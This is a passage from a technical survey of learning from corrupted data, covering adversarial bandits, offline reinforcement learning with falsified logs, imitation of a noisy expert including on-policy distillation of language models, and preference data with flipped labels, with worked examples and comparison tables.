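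A bandit problem shows why. Suppose an adversary can corrupt C rewards and makes a good action look bad whenever the learner tries it. The learner can rule this out only by trying a bad-looking action more than C times. With K actions, the learner loses reward on the order of KC, and *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that no algorithm can avoid this loss.

New trials help with an unknown ε only if the learner keeps trying actions that look bad. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives an example with two actions whose rewards differ by 1/8. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a total loss of at most 1,000 over a million clean trials. It can then try the worse action at most 8,000 times. If that action is actually better by 1/8, an adversary can hide this by lowering its reward by 1/4 each time, for a total corruption of 2,000. The algorithm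 still chooses the other action at least 992,000 times and loses at least 124,000. The learner can try both actions equally often when only the final policy matters, but when every trial counts, as with real deliveries, protecting against unknown corruption means giving up some reward even if all the data turn out to be clean.

An adversary that sees the learner's choice before acting can do more damage, because it can save its corruption budget for rarely chosen actions. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why this badly harms a common method that divides each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action. If that probability is 1%, a false reward is multiplied by 100. Their algorithm avoids this amplification, but its loss still includes a term of order dC that no algorithm can avoid.

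An adversary is weaker if it must corrupt rewards before seeing which action the learner chooses. If the learner picks among 100 actions at random, corruption planned for 1% of the trials affects only about 1% of each action's rewards. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, prove that the best possible dependence on the dimension d falls from d to √d against this weaker adversary. Only randomized algorithms benefit, because an adversary can predict the choices of a deterministic one.

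## Logged data with rewards: what algorithms achieve

Every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least order dHε. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm whose loss is fairly close to this bound when the log covers every direction of the feature space. When the log covers only what a good policy would encounter, their guarantee is weaker and the learner needs to know ε. Later work has sought better rates and extended the approach to problems with very many features and to environments that change in response to the policy.

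### Regression from the last step backwards

A delivery robot usually gets no reward for turning left at a junction. The turn is valuable only because it makes a later delivery possible. Value iteration accounts for later rewards by working backwards from the last step, where the value of an action is its expected reward. One step earlier, the value is the expected reward plus the value of the next state, which the algorithm has already estimated.

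Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration, does this with a regression that tolerates bad data:

1. Split the N logged transitions at random into H parts, one for each step of a run, and set the value V of every state after step H to zero.
2. For step h, starting with the last, give each transition in part h the target r + V(s′), its reward plus the estimated value of its next state.
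3. Fit weights w so that φ(s, a) · w predicts these targets, using an outlier-resistant regression.
4. Estimate the value of each action as φ(s, a) · w − Γ(s, a), clipped to the possible range of remaining rewards. Γ is a penalty that is large where data is thin.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest estimate, and use that estimate as the state's value for the next round, at step h − 1.

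Linear regression is enough because, in a linear decision process, the expected target is linear in the features whatever the next states' values.

The split gives each regression data that didn't influence the values in its targets. This simplifies the analysis and avoids an extra factor of √d, but each regression uses only N/H transitions. Zhang and colleagues say that practical versions can skip the split. A random split also spreads out the bad entries. With a million transitions, H = 100 and ε = 1%, each part has about 100 bad entries among 10,000, and the worst part has about 125. With only 10,000 transitions, each part has one bad entry among 100 on average, but at least one part will probably have four or more.

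Zhang and colleagues treat the regression method as replaceable and assume two guarantees for it. If the features vary by at least ξ in every direction, the error in the weights is of order Hε/ξ. Without that condition, the mean squared prediction error on clean data is of order H²ε. Both bounds leave out sampling error and assume that the noise in the rewards is at most of order H. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the first guarantee to several learners at once.

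### When the log covers every direction

With full coverage, the algorithm needs no penalty. Its suboptimality is at most of the order of

H³ε/ξ,

plus sampling error that vanishes as N grows. Here ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix, which can't exceed 1/d. At ξ = 1/d the bound is dH³ε, so it matches the unavoidable loss in d and ε but is too large by a factor of H².

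One factor of H arises because the targets include up to H of future reward, which makes the error at a single step of order Hε/ξ. A second arises because these errors add up over H steps. The third allows for the worst case of the split, in which one part contains all the bad entries. That is very unlikely when a large log is split at random, and *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) obtains H²ε/ξ with much the same method.

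Here the learner needs to know ε only if the regression uses it, because the rest of the algorithm doesn't. No guarantee is possible once ε exceeds ξ, because the adversary then controls the data in the rarest direction.

### When the log covers only a good policy

Most logs have gaps, and Zhang and colleagues measure partial coverage by the relative condition number κ. In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy uses a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the log. If half of the policy's steps are lift rides and lift rides make up 10% of the log, κ is at least 5. κ is 1 if the log records the comparison policy itself, and infinite if the policy does something that never appears in the log.

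The penalty is needed here because an algorithm that chooses the highest estimate tends to choose actions that the data overrate, either by chance or because someone falsified the records. If the penalty at every state-action pair is at least as large as the possible error there, the estimates are never too high. The learned policy then falls short of the comparison policy by at most twice the total penalty that the comparison policy would collect. Large penalties at pairs that the comparison policy never visits don't affect this bound.

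In the tabular case, the part of the penalty that covers corruption is of order H√(ε/ν), where ν is the state-action pair's share of the log. In the earlier choice between lift and stairs, H = 1, ε = 5%, and the lift accounts for 10% of the log and the stairs for 90%. The penalty is 0.71 for the lift and 0.24 for the stairs. Subtracting it from the observed mean rewards lowers the lift from 0.75 to 0.04 and the stairs from 0.50 to 0.26, so the robot takes the stairs. Because the penalty depends on ε, the algorithm needs ε, or a good upper bound on it, as an input.

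The resulting suboptimality is of order √(dκε), multiplied by about H²√d:

H²√d × √(dκε) = H²d√(κε).

The comparison policy can be any policy the log covers, so with enough clean data the algorithm finds the best such policy. With corrupted data, it falls short of that policy by at most this amount.

Because the bound scales with the square root of ε, cleaning the data lowers it slowly. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% shrinks the bound by a factor of only 3.2. Shrinking it tenfold requires reducing ε to 0.01%, which means going from 100 false entries to one in a log of 10,000 transitions. If the bound were linear in ε, going from 100 to ten would be enough.

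### Is the square root necessary?

The square root comes from the second regression guarantee, which limits only the average squared error. If an adversary falsifies every record of a pair whose share of the log is ε, the prediction for that pair can be wrong by H while all the others are right, so the average squared error is H²ε. No regression can avoid this. But an error of H/10 at a pair whose share is 100ε also satisfies the guarantee, even though an adversary who controls 1% of that pair's records can shift its average target by only about H/100.

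A penalty of order H × min(1, ε/ν) is therefore enough for a table. The comparison policy uses each pair at most κ times as often as the log does, so each of the d pairs adds at most about κHε to the policy's average penalty per step. The total over H steps is of order H²dκε, which is linear in ε. This calculation is not a published theorem, but Zhang and colleagues note that the linear penalty is the smaller of the two for any pair with a share of at least ε.

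The difficulty arises when pairs share features. Zhang and colleagues simulated both penalties with a million samples of three features and ε = 1%. The linear penalty stayed close to the largest error an adversary could cause when the data covered all three directions well. As coverage of one direction thinned, the penalty grew far beyond that error, and it would grow further with more data. The square-root penalty was too large under good coverage but stayed bounded under poor coverage. Neither penalty is tight, and Zhang and colleagues left finding a better one as an open problem. Their penalty did improve an earlier online algorithm, raising the corruption it can tolerate over T runs from T^(−3/4) to T^(−1/2), or from 0.1% to 1% for 10,000 runs.

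Nika and colleagues made some progress in games between two opponents, where the goal is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. When only the clean data has adequate coverage, their loss is of order H²d^(3/2)√ε. If no feature vector is too short, the loss is of order H²d³ε, which is smaller whenever the first bound is informative. However, the log has to cover anything either player might do while the other plays the equilibrium strategy. With a single player this would mean covering every policy, so the result doesn't settle Zhang and colleagues' question.

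They also state a bound linear in ε for adversaries who can change only rewards and next states. This bound can't hold as stated if the adversary chooses which entries to change. When lift rides make up a share ε of the log, an adversary can falsify the results of all of them and leave the learner at least 0.25 worse off per delivery, yet the bound in this case goes to zero with ε. A linear rate is more plausible when false entries are equally common in every situation.

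### Giving uncertain samples less weight

Ye and colleagues obtain a linear rate for executed corruption, where a run continues from whatever the adversary has changed. If a tampered lift takes a robot to the wrong floor, the rest of the run accurately records what happens on that floor, so only the lift ride counts as corrupted.

Ye and colleagues measure corruption by size instead of counting bad entries. For each transition, they take how much the interference shifts the sum of the expected reward and the value of the next state. These amounts add up to the total corruption ζ, which they assume the learner knows. A reward shifted by 0.01 adds 0.01 to ζ, whereas under Zhang and colleagues' model it would count as one bad transition like any other.

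In an ordinary least-squares fit, corruption can raise the total squared error on the log to the order of ζ, which again leads to a square root. Ye and colleagues avoid this by dividing each sample's squared error by

σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α),

where α is a constant chosen in advance and uᵢ is the sample's uncertainty. The uncertainty is high if two value functions can differ a lot at this sample while nearly agreeing on the rest of the log.

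Let L be the weighted sum of squared errors. By the definition of uᵢ, the error at sample i is at most about uᵢ√L. After the division by σᵢ², its influence is at most of order α√L, so all the corruption together contributes at most of order αζ√L. Hence

L ≤ (sampling error) + (order αζ√L),

and √L is at most of the order of αζ plus the square root of the sampling error. The overall error is now linear in ζ.

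For a table, the uncertainty of a pair is 1 divided by the square root of its weighted number of records. If α = 1/50, pairs with at least 2,500 records keep their full weight, a pair with 1,000 records counts as if it had 400, and one with 100 counts as if it had four. All the records of a pair get the same weight, so the weighting doesn't change the pair's average. It does reduce the penalty for a pair with few records, from the order of √(ζ/m) to the order of ζ/m, where m is the number of records. Zhang and colleagues compared these two penalties. For the lift, with 500 false results among 1,000, they are 0.71 and 0.5. When pairs share features, the weighting also affects the fit, because it stops a few unusual records from pulling the shared feature weights too far.

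The uncertainties and the weights depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with every σᵢ at 1 and recalculates until no σᵢ² more than doubles in a round. The values can only rise, and they have an upper limit, so the process always stops.

Ye and colleagues' theorem covers general function classes. For linear problems, the corruption adds a loss of order

dζ/n,

which matches their lower bound. It is no larger than the sampling error, in order of magnitude, as long as ζ is at most about √n, or 100 for 10,000 runs. In that range, a learner who doesn't know ζ can set α in proportion to 1/√n.

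Ye and colleagues contrast this rate with the square root in Zhang and colleagues' partial-coverage bound. But dζ/n requires a log that varies well in every direction, and under that condition Zhang and colleagues' bound is linear too. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because their reward scales and corruption models differ. Ye and colleagues assume the corruption is executed, measured by its total size and known to the learner, while Zhang and colleagues let an adversary rewrite a share of a finished log by any amount.

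### Tests of uncertainty weighting

Ye and colleagues' practical version, UWMSG, builds on an existing method called Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). MSG trains a group of neural networks to estimate the value of each action and uses their disagreement as the penalty. UWMSG also uses the disagreement to give uncertain samples less weight. With all weights set to 1, UWMSG is the same as MSG, so comparing the two isolates the effect of weighting.

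The experiments used standard logs for three simulated robots and altered a random share of the transitions in one of four ways: replacing rewards with random numbers, adding noise to next states, reversing and rescaling rewards, or moving next states to nearby ones that a separately trained network rated worst. These changes were made after collection, so the experiments test corruption of recorded data, unlike the theory. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, with UWMSG first and MSG second.

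| Robot | Random rewards | Random next states | Adversarial rewards | Adversarial next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,300 / 4,340 | 1,425 / 213 | 1,017 / 243 | 4,144 / −87 |
| Walker2d | 2,190 / 539 | 2,279 / 2,123 | 1,433 / 606 | 946 / 506 |
| Hopper | 2,021 / 1,600 | 2,116 / 1,553 | 751 / 651 | 931 / 718 |

UWMSG averaged 2,213 and MSG 1,084, the 104% improvement that Ye and colleagues report. EDAC and SAC-N averaged 630 and 607. UWMSG beat MSG in all twelve cases, but about two thirds of the total gain came from HalfCheetah, whose returns are on a larger scale. The improvement was 195% for HalfCheetah, 81% for Walker2d and 29% for Hopper. With random rewards on HalfCheetah, SAC-N scored 7,358 without weighting, slightly more than UWMSG. MSG's results there varied greatly between training runs, so part of UWMSG's gain over MSG in that case may come from MSG's instability.

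In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tuned the strength of the weighting separately for each task, trying five values, rather than using a known ζ. This would be difficult with only a corrupted log, because comparing settings reliably requires trials in the clean environment.

### More features than runs

A robot with a camera might describe each situation with d = 10,000 features and have only 2,000 recorded runs. The guarantees above are useless here even for clean data, because their sampling error grows with d. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* avoids this by assuming that only s of the d features matter, though the learner doesn't know which. In its setting, an adversary sees the data and can rewrite a fraction ε of the trajectories in full.

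With full coverage, value iteration runs in polynomial time and has a loss of order H³s√ε/ξ. On the same feature scale, Zhang and colleagues' bound is H³√d ε/ξ. Its corruption term is smaller unless d exceeds s²/ε, which is 10,000 for s = 10 and ε = 1%. The √ε in the first bound comes from the regression method, and the paper suggests that a better one may exist.

With partial coverage, the penalty can be large. The estimated and true weights can differ in up to 2s features, and because the learner doesn't know which, the penalty at each pair has to allow for the worst possible set. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each present in 1% of pairs, and s = 10. On average, a pair has only 0.2 of the features in any fixed set of 20. But a typical pair has about 100 features in total, so some set of 20 is nearly always fully present. If the data covers all features equally well, the squared penalty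 is then 100 times what a fixed set would need on average. In the paper's own example, each feature is present half the time, which only doubles the squared penalty.

The proposed solution is an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Value iteration chooses its policy after estimating values, so it has to guard against overestimation at every state-action pair. The critic evaluates a policy that is already fixed, so it only needs to avoid overestimating that policy's total reward from the start of a run. To do this, it finds the lowest total that is consistent with the robust regressions, within a set tolerance.

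The loss then depends on how much computation the regression may use. The more accurate regression searches over sets of features, which takes too long when there are many features, and gives a loss of order H³√(κsε). A polynomial-time regression gives H³√(κs) ε^(1/4), so halving the bound requires a sixteenfold reduction in ε. Even with this regression, the full algorithm has no known polynomial-time implementation, because the critic must still use only value functions with at most s features. Dropping that restriction can bring back a factor of √d.

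### Environments that react to the policy

All these results assume that the environment stays the same when the learned policy is deployed. But if a robot starts using the main corridor at noon, staff may begin to avoid it, and the log no longer describes the building. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies this problem with contaminated data. "Performative" means that rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use. The aim is a stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment its own use creates.

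Pollatos and colleagues' method repeatedly deploys a policy, collects a log and retrains on it. In each log, a share ε of the transitions can have false rewards and next states, as in Huber's model. Training follows gradients averaged over the log, and a single huge false reward can ruin such an average. The method therefore finds the median of each coordinate of the reward-dependent gradient and averages only the share 1 − ε of values closest to it, which requires knowing ε. It also mixes some random behaviour into each policy so that every state-action pair keeps appearing in the logs.

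If the environment doesn't react too strongly, the process settles at a distance of order √ε from a stable policy, measured by how often the two policies use each state-action pair. Here the square root arises instead because the training objective is curved like a parabola near its maximum. The error in the gradients is linear in ε, and so is the resulting shortfall in the objective, which corresponds to a distance of order √ε. Pollatos and colleagues leave open whether this rate is the best possible.

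The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid, with 1,000 trajectories per round. Larger false rewards made plain averaging oscillate more from round to round but hardly affected the robust version. Raising ε affected both. The plots show whether retraining converges, but not how much reward the final policy earns. The convergence theorem requires strong regularisation, with a coefficient in the tens of thousands or more for this grid, while the experiments used 0.001. The method therefore seems to work far outside the conditions of its theorem.

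### How much corruption the bounds allow

The table compares the corruption terms, leaving out sampling error. The last column gives the rate ε at which each bound reaches the largest possible reward and becomes uninformative. These rates are calculated with all constants set to 1, for a small problem with H = 10, d = 10 and κ = 1. Coverage is as even as possible, with ξ = 1/d. The sparse results use s = 10 and ξ = 1, which their feature scale allows.

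| Result | Unit of corruption | Coverage | Order of the loss | Required knowledge | Uninformative from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, no penalty | Transition | Every direction | H³ε/ξ | None, unless the regression needs ε | 1 in 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with penalty | Transition | Comparison policy | H²d√(κε) | ε | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nika and colleagues, clean coverage | Transition | Either player's deviations from equilibrium | H²d^(3/2)√ε | ε | 1 in 100,000 |
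| The same, no short feature vectors | Transition | As above | H²d³ε | ε | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ye and colleagues | Total size ζ, during collection | Every direction | dζ/n, with rewards of at most 1 per run | ζ | 1 in 100, with ε = ζ/(nH) |
| Sparse value iteration | Trajectory | Every direction | H³s√ε/ξ | Whatever the regression needs | 1 in a million |
| Sparse actor-critic, slow regression | Trajectory | Optimal policy | H³√(κsε) | ε and s | 1 in 100,000 |
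| Sparse actor-critic, fast regression | Trajectory | Optimal policy | H³√(κs) ε^(1/4) | ε and s | 1 in 10 billion |
| Pollatos and colleagues | Transition | Every pair | Distance √ε from a stable policy | ε | Not comparable |

At the same sizes, the unavoidable loss dHε reaches the largest possible reward only when ε is 10%. Zhang and colleagues' full-coverage bound reaches it at 0.1%, entirely because of its extra factor of H². With 100 steps per run instead of ten, the unavoidable loss would still reach the maximum at 10%, but the bound would become uninformative at one bad transition in 100,000.

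## An expert who makes random errors at every step

Sriraman and colleagues study a demonstrator who follows the policy

π*_η = (1 − η)π* + ην.

Here π* is the clean policy, η is the per-action noise rate and ν is the noise distribution. The formula has the form of Huber's mixture but applies to single actions, and the demonstrator carries out the noisy actions. The learner sees only the noisy demonstrations and has to match the clean policy. In the delivery example, the operator's hand slips now and then, and the robot should learn to deliver parcels without the slips.

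Even a modest η affects nearly every long run. With η = 0.1 and H = 50, the probability that a run has no noisy step is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so ε is about 99.5% when counted by trajectory.

The motivation comes from training language models, where a small "student" model often learns from a larger "teacher". In practice, the student tends to learn more when the teacher comments on the student's own answers than when the student copies the teacher's. Foster and colleagues had shown that copying a clean expert is optimal in the worst case, so Sriraman and colleagues looked to the teacher's mistakes to explain the difference.

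### What fixed recordings can teach

Ordinary cloning also copies the expert's random errors. With unlimited data, the clone performs like the noisy expert, so if every error ruins a delivery, it delivers 0.5% of its parcels.

A learner that knows η and ν can correct for them by fitting the noisy version of each candidate policy to the data. It minimises the sum of

−log[(1 − η)π(a | s) + ην(a | s)].

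Suppose the operator always means to turn left, and a slip is equally likely to go left or right. At η = 0.1, 95% of the recorded turns go left. The corrected fit selects the policy that would produce 95% left turns after the noise is added, which is the policy of always turning left. The fit's error goes to zero as the data grow.

The difficulty is the amount of data. Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between the clean expert's runs and the learned policy's runs, which limits the loss in reward. To bring D² below a target Δ, the corrected fit needs a number of runs of the order of

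(1 + ηκ) × (1 − η)^−(H+2) × log|Π| / Δ,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The constant κ describes how well the noise can hide an expert's rare actions, and it equals 1 for deterministic policies. A clean expert requires only log|Π|/Δ runs. The table gives the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2), which accounts for most of the difference.

| η (per action) | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
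|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 24,000 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 14 | 190 | over 10^22 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 240 | 46,000 | over 10^45 |

The noise costs little while η is well below 1/H, and the cost grows exponentially beyond that.

No other method that learns from fixed recordings can avoid this growth. Suppose a corridor has 49 junctions, and any wrong turn leads to a dead end for the rest of the run. At the 50th step, the operator puts the parcel on either the left or the right desk. The learner knows everything about the operator except which desk is correct. If every slip in the corridor is a wrong turn, a noisy run reaches the desks with probability 0.9^49, or about once in 175 runs. The other 174 runs look the same whichever desk is correct, so even knowing η and ν exactly doesn't help. With 99 junctions, only about one run in 34,000 reaches the desks.

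Sriraman and colleagues use constructions like this one to derive a lower bound of order ηκ(1 − η)^−(H+1)/Δ for every offline algorithm. As stated, the bound applies only when the target Δ is very small, below about 10^−17 for κ = 1 and H = 50. The corridor example has no such restriction. With far fewer than (1 − η)^−(H+1) runs, no learner can reliably pick the right desk, and picking the wrong one gives the largest possible distance, D² = 1.

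The constant κ matters when the expert randomises. Suppose the operator either never rings a bell or rings it at one step in 1,000. In clean data, a single ring rules out the first policy. If η = 0.1 and the noise rings the bell half the time, the recorded rate is 5% under the first policy and 5.09% under the second. This difference equals one standard deviation of the recorded rate only after about 59,000 steps. The domination condition limits this effect. It requires that, for any action either of two compared policies might take, the probability under ν is at most κ times the sum of the probabilities under the two policies. Deterministic policies always satisfy it with κ = 1, because each gives its chosen action a probability of 1. Without the condition, the number of runs needed grows as 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ.

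### Bad cells and bad rows

Similarly, independent errors in single cells spoil most rows of a wide data table. According to *Cellwise Outliers*, speakers at seminars in Zürich presented this as an open problem in the early 1980s.

Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009) showed in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* that methods designed for bad rows spread the damage from bad cells, because they combine columns. If 30% of the cells in each of two columns are bad, 51% of the row sums contain a bad cell. In a simulated table of 15 columns with 15% bad cells, only about 9% of the rows were clean. Two estimators that can withstand almost 50% bad rows drifted without limit as the bad values grew, while the median of each column hardly moved. For a broad class of estimators that treat all linear combinations of columns alike, the tolerable share of bad cells falls from 50% with one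 column to 7% with ten and below 1% with 100.

*Cellwise Outliers* reviews later methods that discard cells instead of rows. One of them, DDC, predicts each cell from the other cells in its row and flags large differences. In a table of cars, it flagged the width of a Fiat 500 Abarth, which was normal for cars in general but too small for a car with its speed and acceleration. Another method, cellMCD, chooses which cells to ignore while it estimates the correlations between columns. It incurs a penalty for every cell it ignores and by default has to keep at least 75% of each column.

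The same idea suits falsified records but not executed errors. If each run is a row, a slip at step 10 determines which states fill the remaining columns. The later entries are accurate, so there is nothing to discard, but they may describe states the clean expert would never visit. If the run ended in a side corridor, no rule for choosing cells can recover what the clean expert would have done at the desks.

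### Asking the expert about the learner's own runs

The remedy is to let the robot follow its own current policy while the learner asks the noisy expert what to do at every state the robot reaches. The expert's answers serve only as training labels, so a wrong answer at step 10 spoils one label and leaves the next 40 states unchanged. The labels therefore resemble a table row with independent bad cells.

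In the corridor example, the learner already knows the way to the desks, so it reaches them in every run. If a slip at the desks is equally likely to go either way, 95% of the answers there are correct. A handful of runs is then enough, whereas several hundred fixed recordings would be needed.

Sriraman and colleagues prove the general version. Let D²_label be the squared Hellinger distance between the noisy expert's labels and the labels that a noisy copy of the learned policy would give, both on the learner's own runs. Under the domination condition, D² is at most of the order of

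(1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)² × D²_label.

At η = 0.1 and κ = 1, the factor is about 1.4 at any horizon, compared with about 260 for fixed recordings at H = 50.

The bound still leaves the task of finding a policy with a small D²_label. Their main algorithm, NAIL, gives each candidate policy a weight and deploys the weighted mixture. After every run, it raises the weights of the candidates that best predicted the expert's noisy answers. It needs of the order of

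H² log|Π| / ((1 − η)²Δ²)

runs, with no domination condition. The lower bound for this setting is of order ηH/((1 − η)²Δ²), so one factor of H remains unexplained. A second algorithm, NEIL, tries each candidate separately on that candidate's own runs and eliminates it if another policy explains the answers much better. Under the domination condition, the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on H, but it grows in proportion to |Π| instead of log|Π|. Whether one algorithm can avoid both costs under that condition alone is an open question.

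### When the noise is unknown

All of this assumes that the learner knows η and ν, which is rarely realistic. Otherwise, the learner may be unable to identify the clean expert even with unlimited data. Suppose a log has 80% left turns and 20% right turns at a junction. The operator may always mean to turn left but slip to the right 20% of the time, or may never slip and choose right 20% of the time. Or η may be 10%, with the operator meaning to turn left on eight visits in nine and every slip going right. All three explanations fit the log equally well, and asking the operator more often would give the same proportions.

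Assuming a deterministic expert rules out the second and third explanations, but that isn't enough on its own. The operator could always mean to turn right and slip to the left 80% of the time. Sriraman and colleagues therefore add two assumptions: η is at most α, and ν gives no action a probability above ρ, with

α(1 + ρ) < 1.

The correct action then has a probability of at least 1 − α and every other action at most αρ, so the correct action is always the most common one. If the noise can produce the same wrong action every time, as when an operator always confuses the same two corridors, ρ is 1 and α has to be below one half, which is also the limit for arbitrary contamination. If the noise never gives any action more than a 10% chance, as with random typing errors, α can be as high as 90%.

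Under these assumptions, an algorithm called NAILGUN learns from the expert's answers without knowing η or ν, though it needs α and ρ. At each state, it takes the action with the most weight among the candidate policies. It then multiplies a candidate's weight by √((1 − α)/(αρ)) for every answer the candidate predicted correctly. If the robot departs from the clean expert's choice during a run, candidates with at least half the total weight were wrong somewhere on that run. Their weight relative to the expert's falls by a constant factor on average, however long the run. With a million candidates, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the proof shows that at most 53 runs contain a mistake on average, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

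The table compares the guarantees for 1,000 candidates, η = α = 0.1, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.01. For a deterministic expert, this Δ limits the loss to 4% of the largest total reward under Sriraman and colleagues' version of the reward bound. The numbers are calculated with all constants set to 1, so they are useful only for comparison.

| Method | Noise | Domination condition | Runs, H = 50 | Runs, H = 200 |
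|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings | Known | Yes | 180,000 | 1.3 trillion |
| Fixed recordings | Known | No | 150 million | 1,100 trillion |
| NAIL | Known | No | 210 million | 3.4 billion |
| NEIL | Known | Yes | 940,000 | 940,000 |
| NAILGUN, deterministic expert | Unknown | Always holds | 960 | 960 |

At 50 steps, the guarantees for NAIL and NEIL are still weaker than those for fixed recordings under the same conditions. NAIL's guarantee becomes stronger at 56 steps. NEIL's becomes stronger once (1 − η)^−H exceeds the number of candidates, which happens here at 66 steps. For a deterministic expert, NAILGUN's guarantee is already far stronger at 50 steps, even though it assumes less knowledge of the noise.

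### Experiments with language models

These algorithms keep a weight or a test for every candidate policy, which is impossible with neural networks. The practical counterpart is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token (a word or part of one). The standard version samples the student's tokens at random from its own probabilities. Sriraman and colleagues changed this so that the student always generates its most likely token, as it would in use, while training still compares the full probabilities of student and teacher. They tested two versions, NAIL-F, in which the teacher draws a token for the student to predict, and NAIL-R, in which the student draws a token for the teacher to score.

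The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. At η = 0.2, the teacher replaced a total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total, every later one was random. Independent errors alone would make about 17% of the totals wrong, but with the added rule about 73% are wrong. Only 0.29% of the teacher's runs are correct throughout.

Both NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy. Cloning and both standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Cloning's failure is unsurprising, since only about 8,800 of its three million recordings were clean, and the expert had needed roughly 160,000 clean examples to master the task.

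Standard distillation failed even though it also used the student's own runs. A student that matches the noisy teacher gives the correct total a probability of 83% and each wrong total about 3%. If it samples from these probabilities, it makes errors as often as the teacher does, and the teacher's feedback after an error is random. A student that always writes the most likely digit keeps its totals correct and receives useful feedback up to the last one. When Sriraman and colleagues made the student's choices more random at η = 0.2, small amounts of randomness were harmless but larger amounts hurt learning.

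With a noise-free teacher, cloning learned fastest, as the theory predicts. In some tests with shorter sums or lower noise levels, a little noise even helped cloning, possibly because it showed the student how to continue from unusual situations.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, and the student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. Sriraman and colleagues varied the noise by changing the teacher's temperature, since a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where its answers often broke down into random characters. The student solved 9.09% before training.

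With the temperature-1 teacher, every online method clearly beat cloning, and the best reached about 40%. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and both standard forms of distillation ended at 0%. According to the main text, only NAIL-R learned usefully in this case, but in the appendix both NAIL variants finished above the student's original 9.09%. Students can still improve with this teacher because a higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the most likely token after any given text stays the same. A student that matched the teacher exactly and always chose that token would perform equally well at either temperature.

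### Does the student learn from the teacher?

On-policy distillation may also work for reasons unrelated to a noisy expert. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and checked how often the teacher's signal on the final answers was noisy, meaning that it discouraged a correct answer or encouraged a wrong one. They found that 30.6% of the signals were noisy with a teacher of four billion parameters and 50.6% with one of 235 billion, which discouraged almost every answer, right or wrong. This noise rate is different from an error rate η in the teacher's own actions.

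The student improved about equally whether Ding and Zhang trained it on all the answers, only those with noisy signals, or only those without. A fixed penalty on the fifth of tokens that the student itself found least likely worked about as well as the teacher's signals. Suppressing unlikely tokens could also explain part of the gain in the GSM-8K experiment, since that student could already solve some problems. It explains the addition task less well, because it can't teach arithmetic to a model that answers at chance level.

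Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that a single η applies at every state, including states the expert would never have reached. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead lets the teacher's errors grow on texts that the teacher would be unlikely to write. The benefit of asking the expert about the learner's own runs then depends on which states those runs reach, and early in training they may reach the states where the expert's advice is worst. A human operator could likewise struggle to say what a robot should do in a corridor it should not have entered.

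## Preference data with corrupted labels

Each entry in a preference dataset contains two outputs and a label for the one a person chose. Such comparisons are useful because an operator who can't say what a robot should do in an unfamiliar corridor can often still say which of two recorded runs went better. Developers of language models also use them widely, with people choosing between two answers to the same prompt. The data contain no rewards, so the learner has to infer them from the choices, and false labels give it a wrong estimate of what people want.

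Most methods link choices to rewards through the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If outputs a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), a person prefers a with probability

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With a reward gap of 1, people choose the better output 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. An occasional choice of the worse output is therefore part of the clean data. The choices reveal only gaps, since adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities.

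Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the labels and then looks for a policy with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training, and charges a policy β times its divergence from π_ref. The best policy π under that charge satisfies

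r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels. DPO can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the labels.

### What can go wrong with a comparison

The mildest form of corruption flips each label at random with a known probability q. If people choose one output over another 90% of the time and q is 20%, the recorded share is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. The learner can recover the true share by computing (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.9. This correction magnifies sampling error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q), but the error vanishes as the data grow. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2026) flipped about 38% of the labels in a small synthetic dataset and trained GPT-2 Large with three different corrected losses. According to a larger model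 acting as judge, all three policies still beat the starting model on roughly 65% of prompts.

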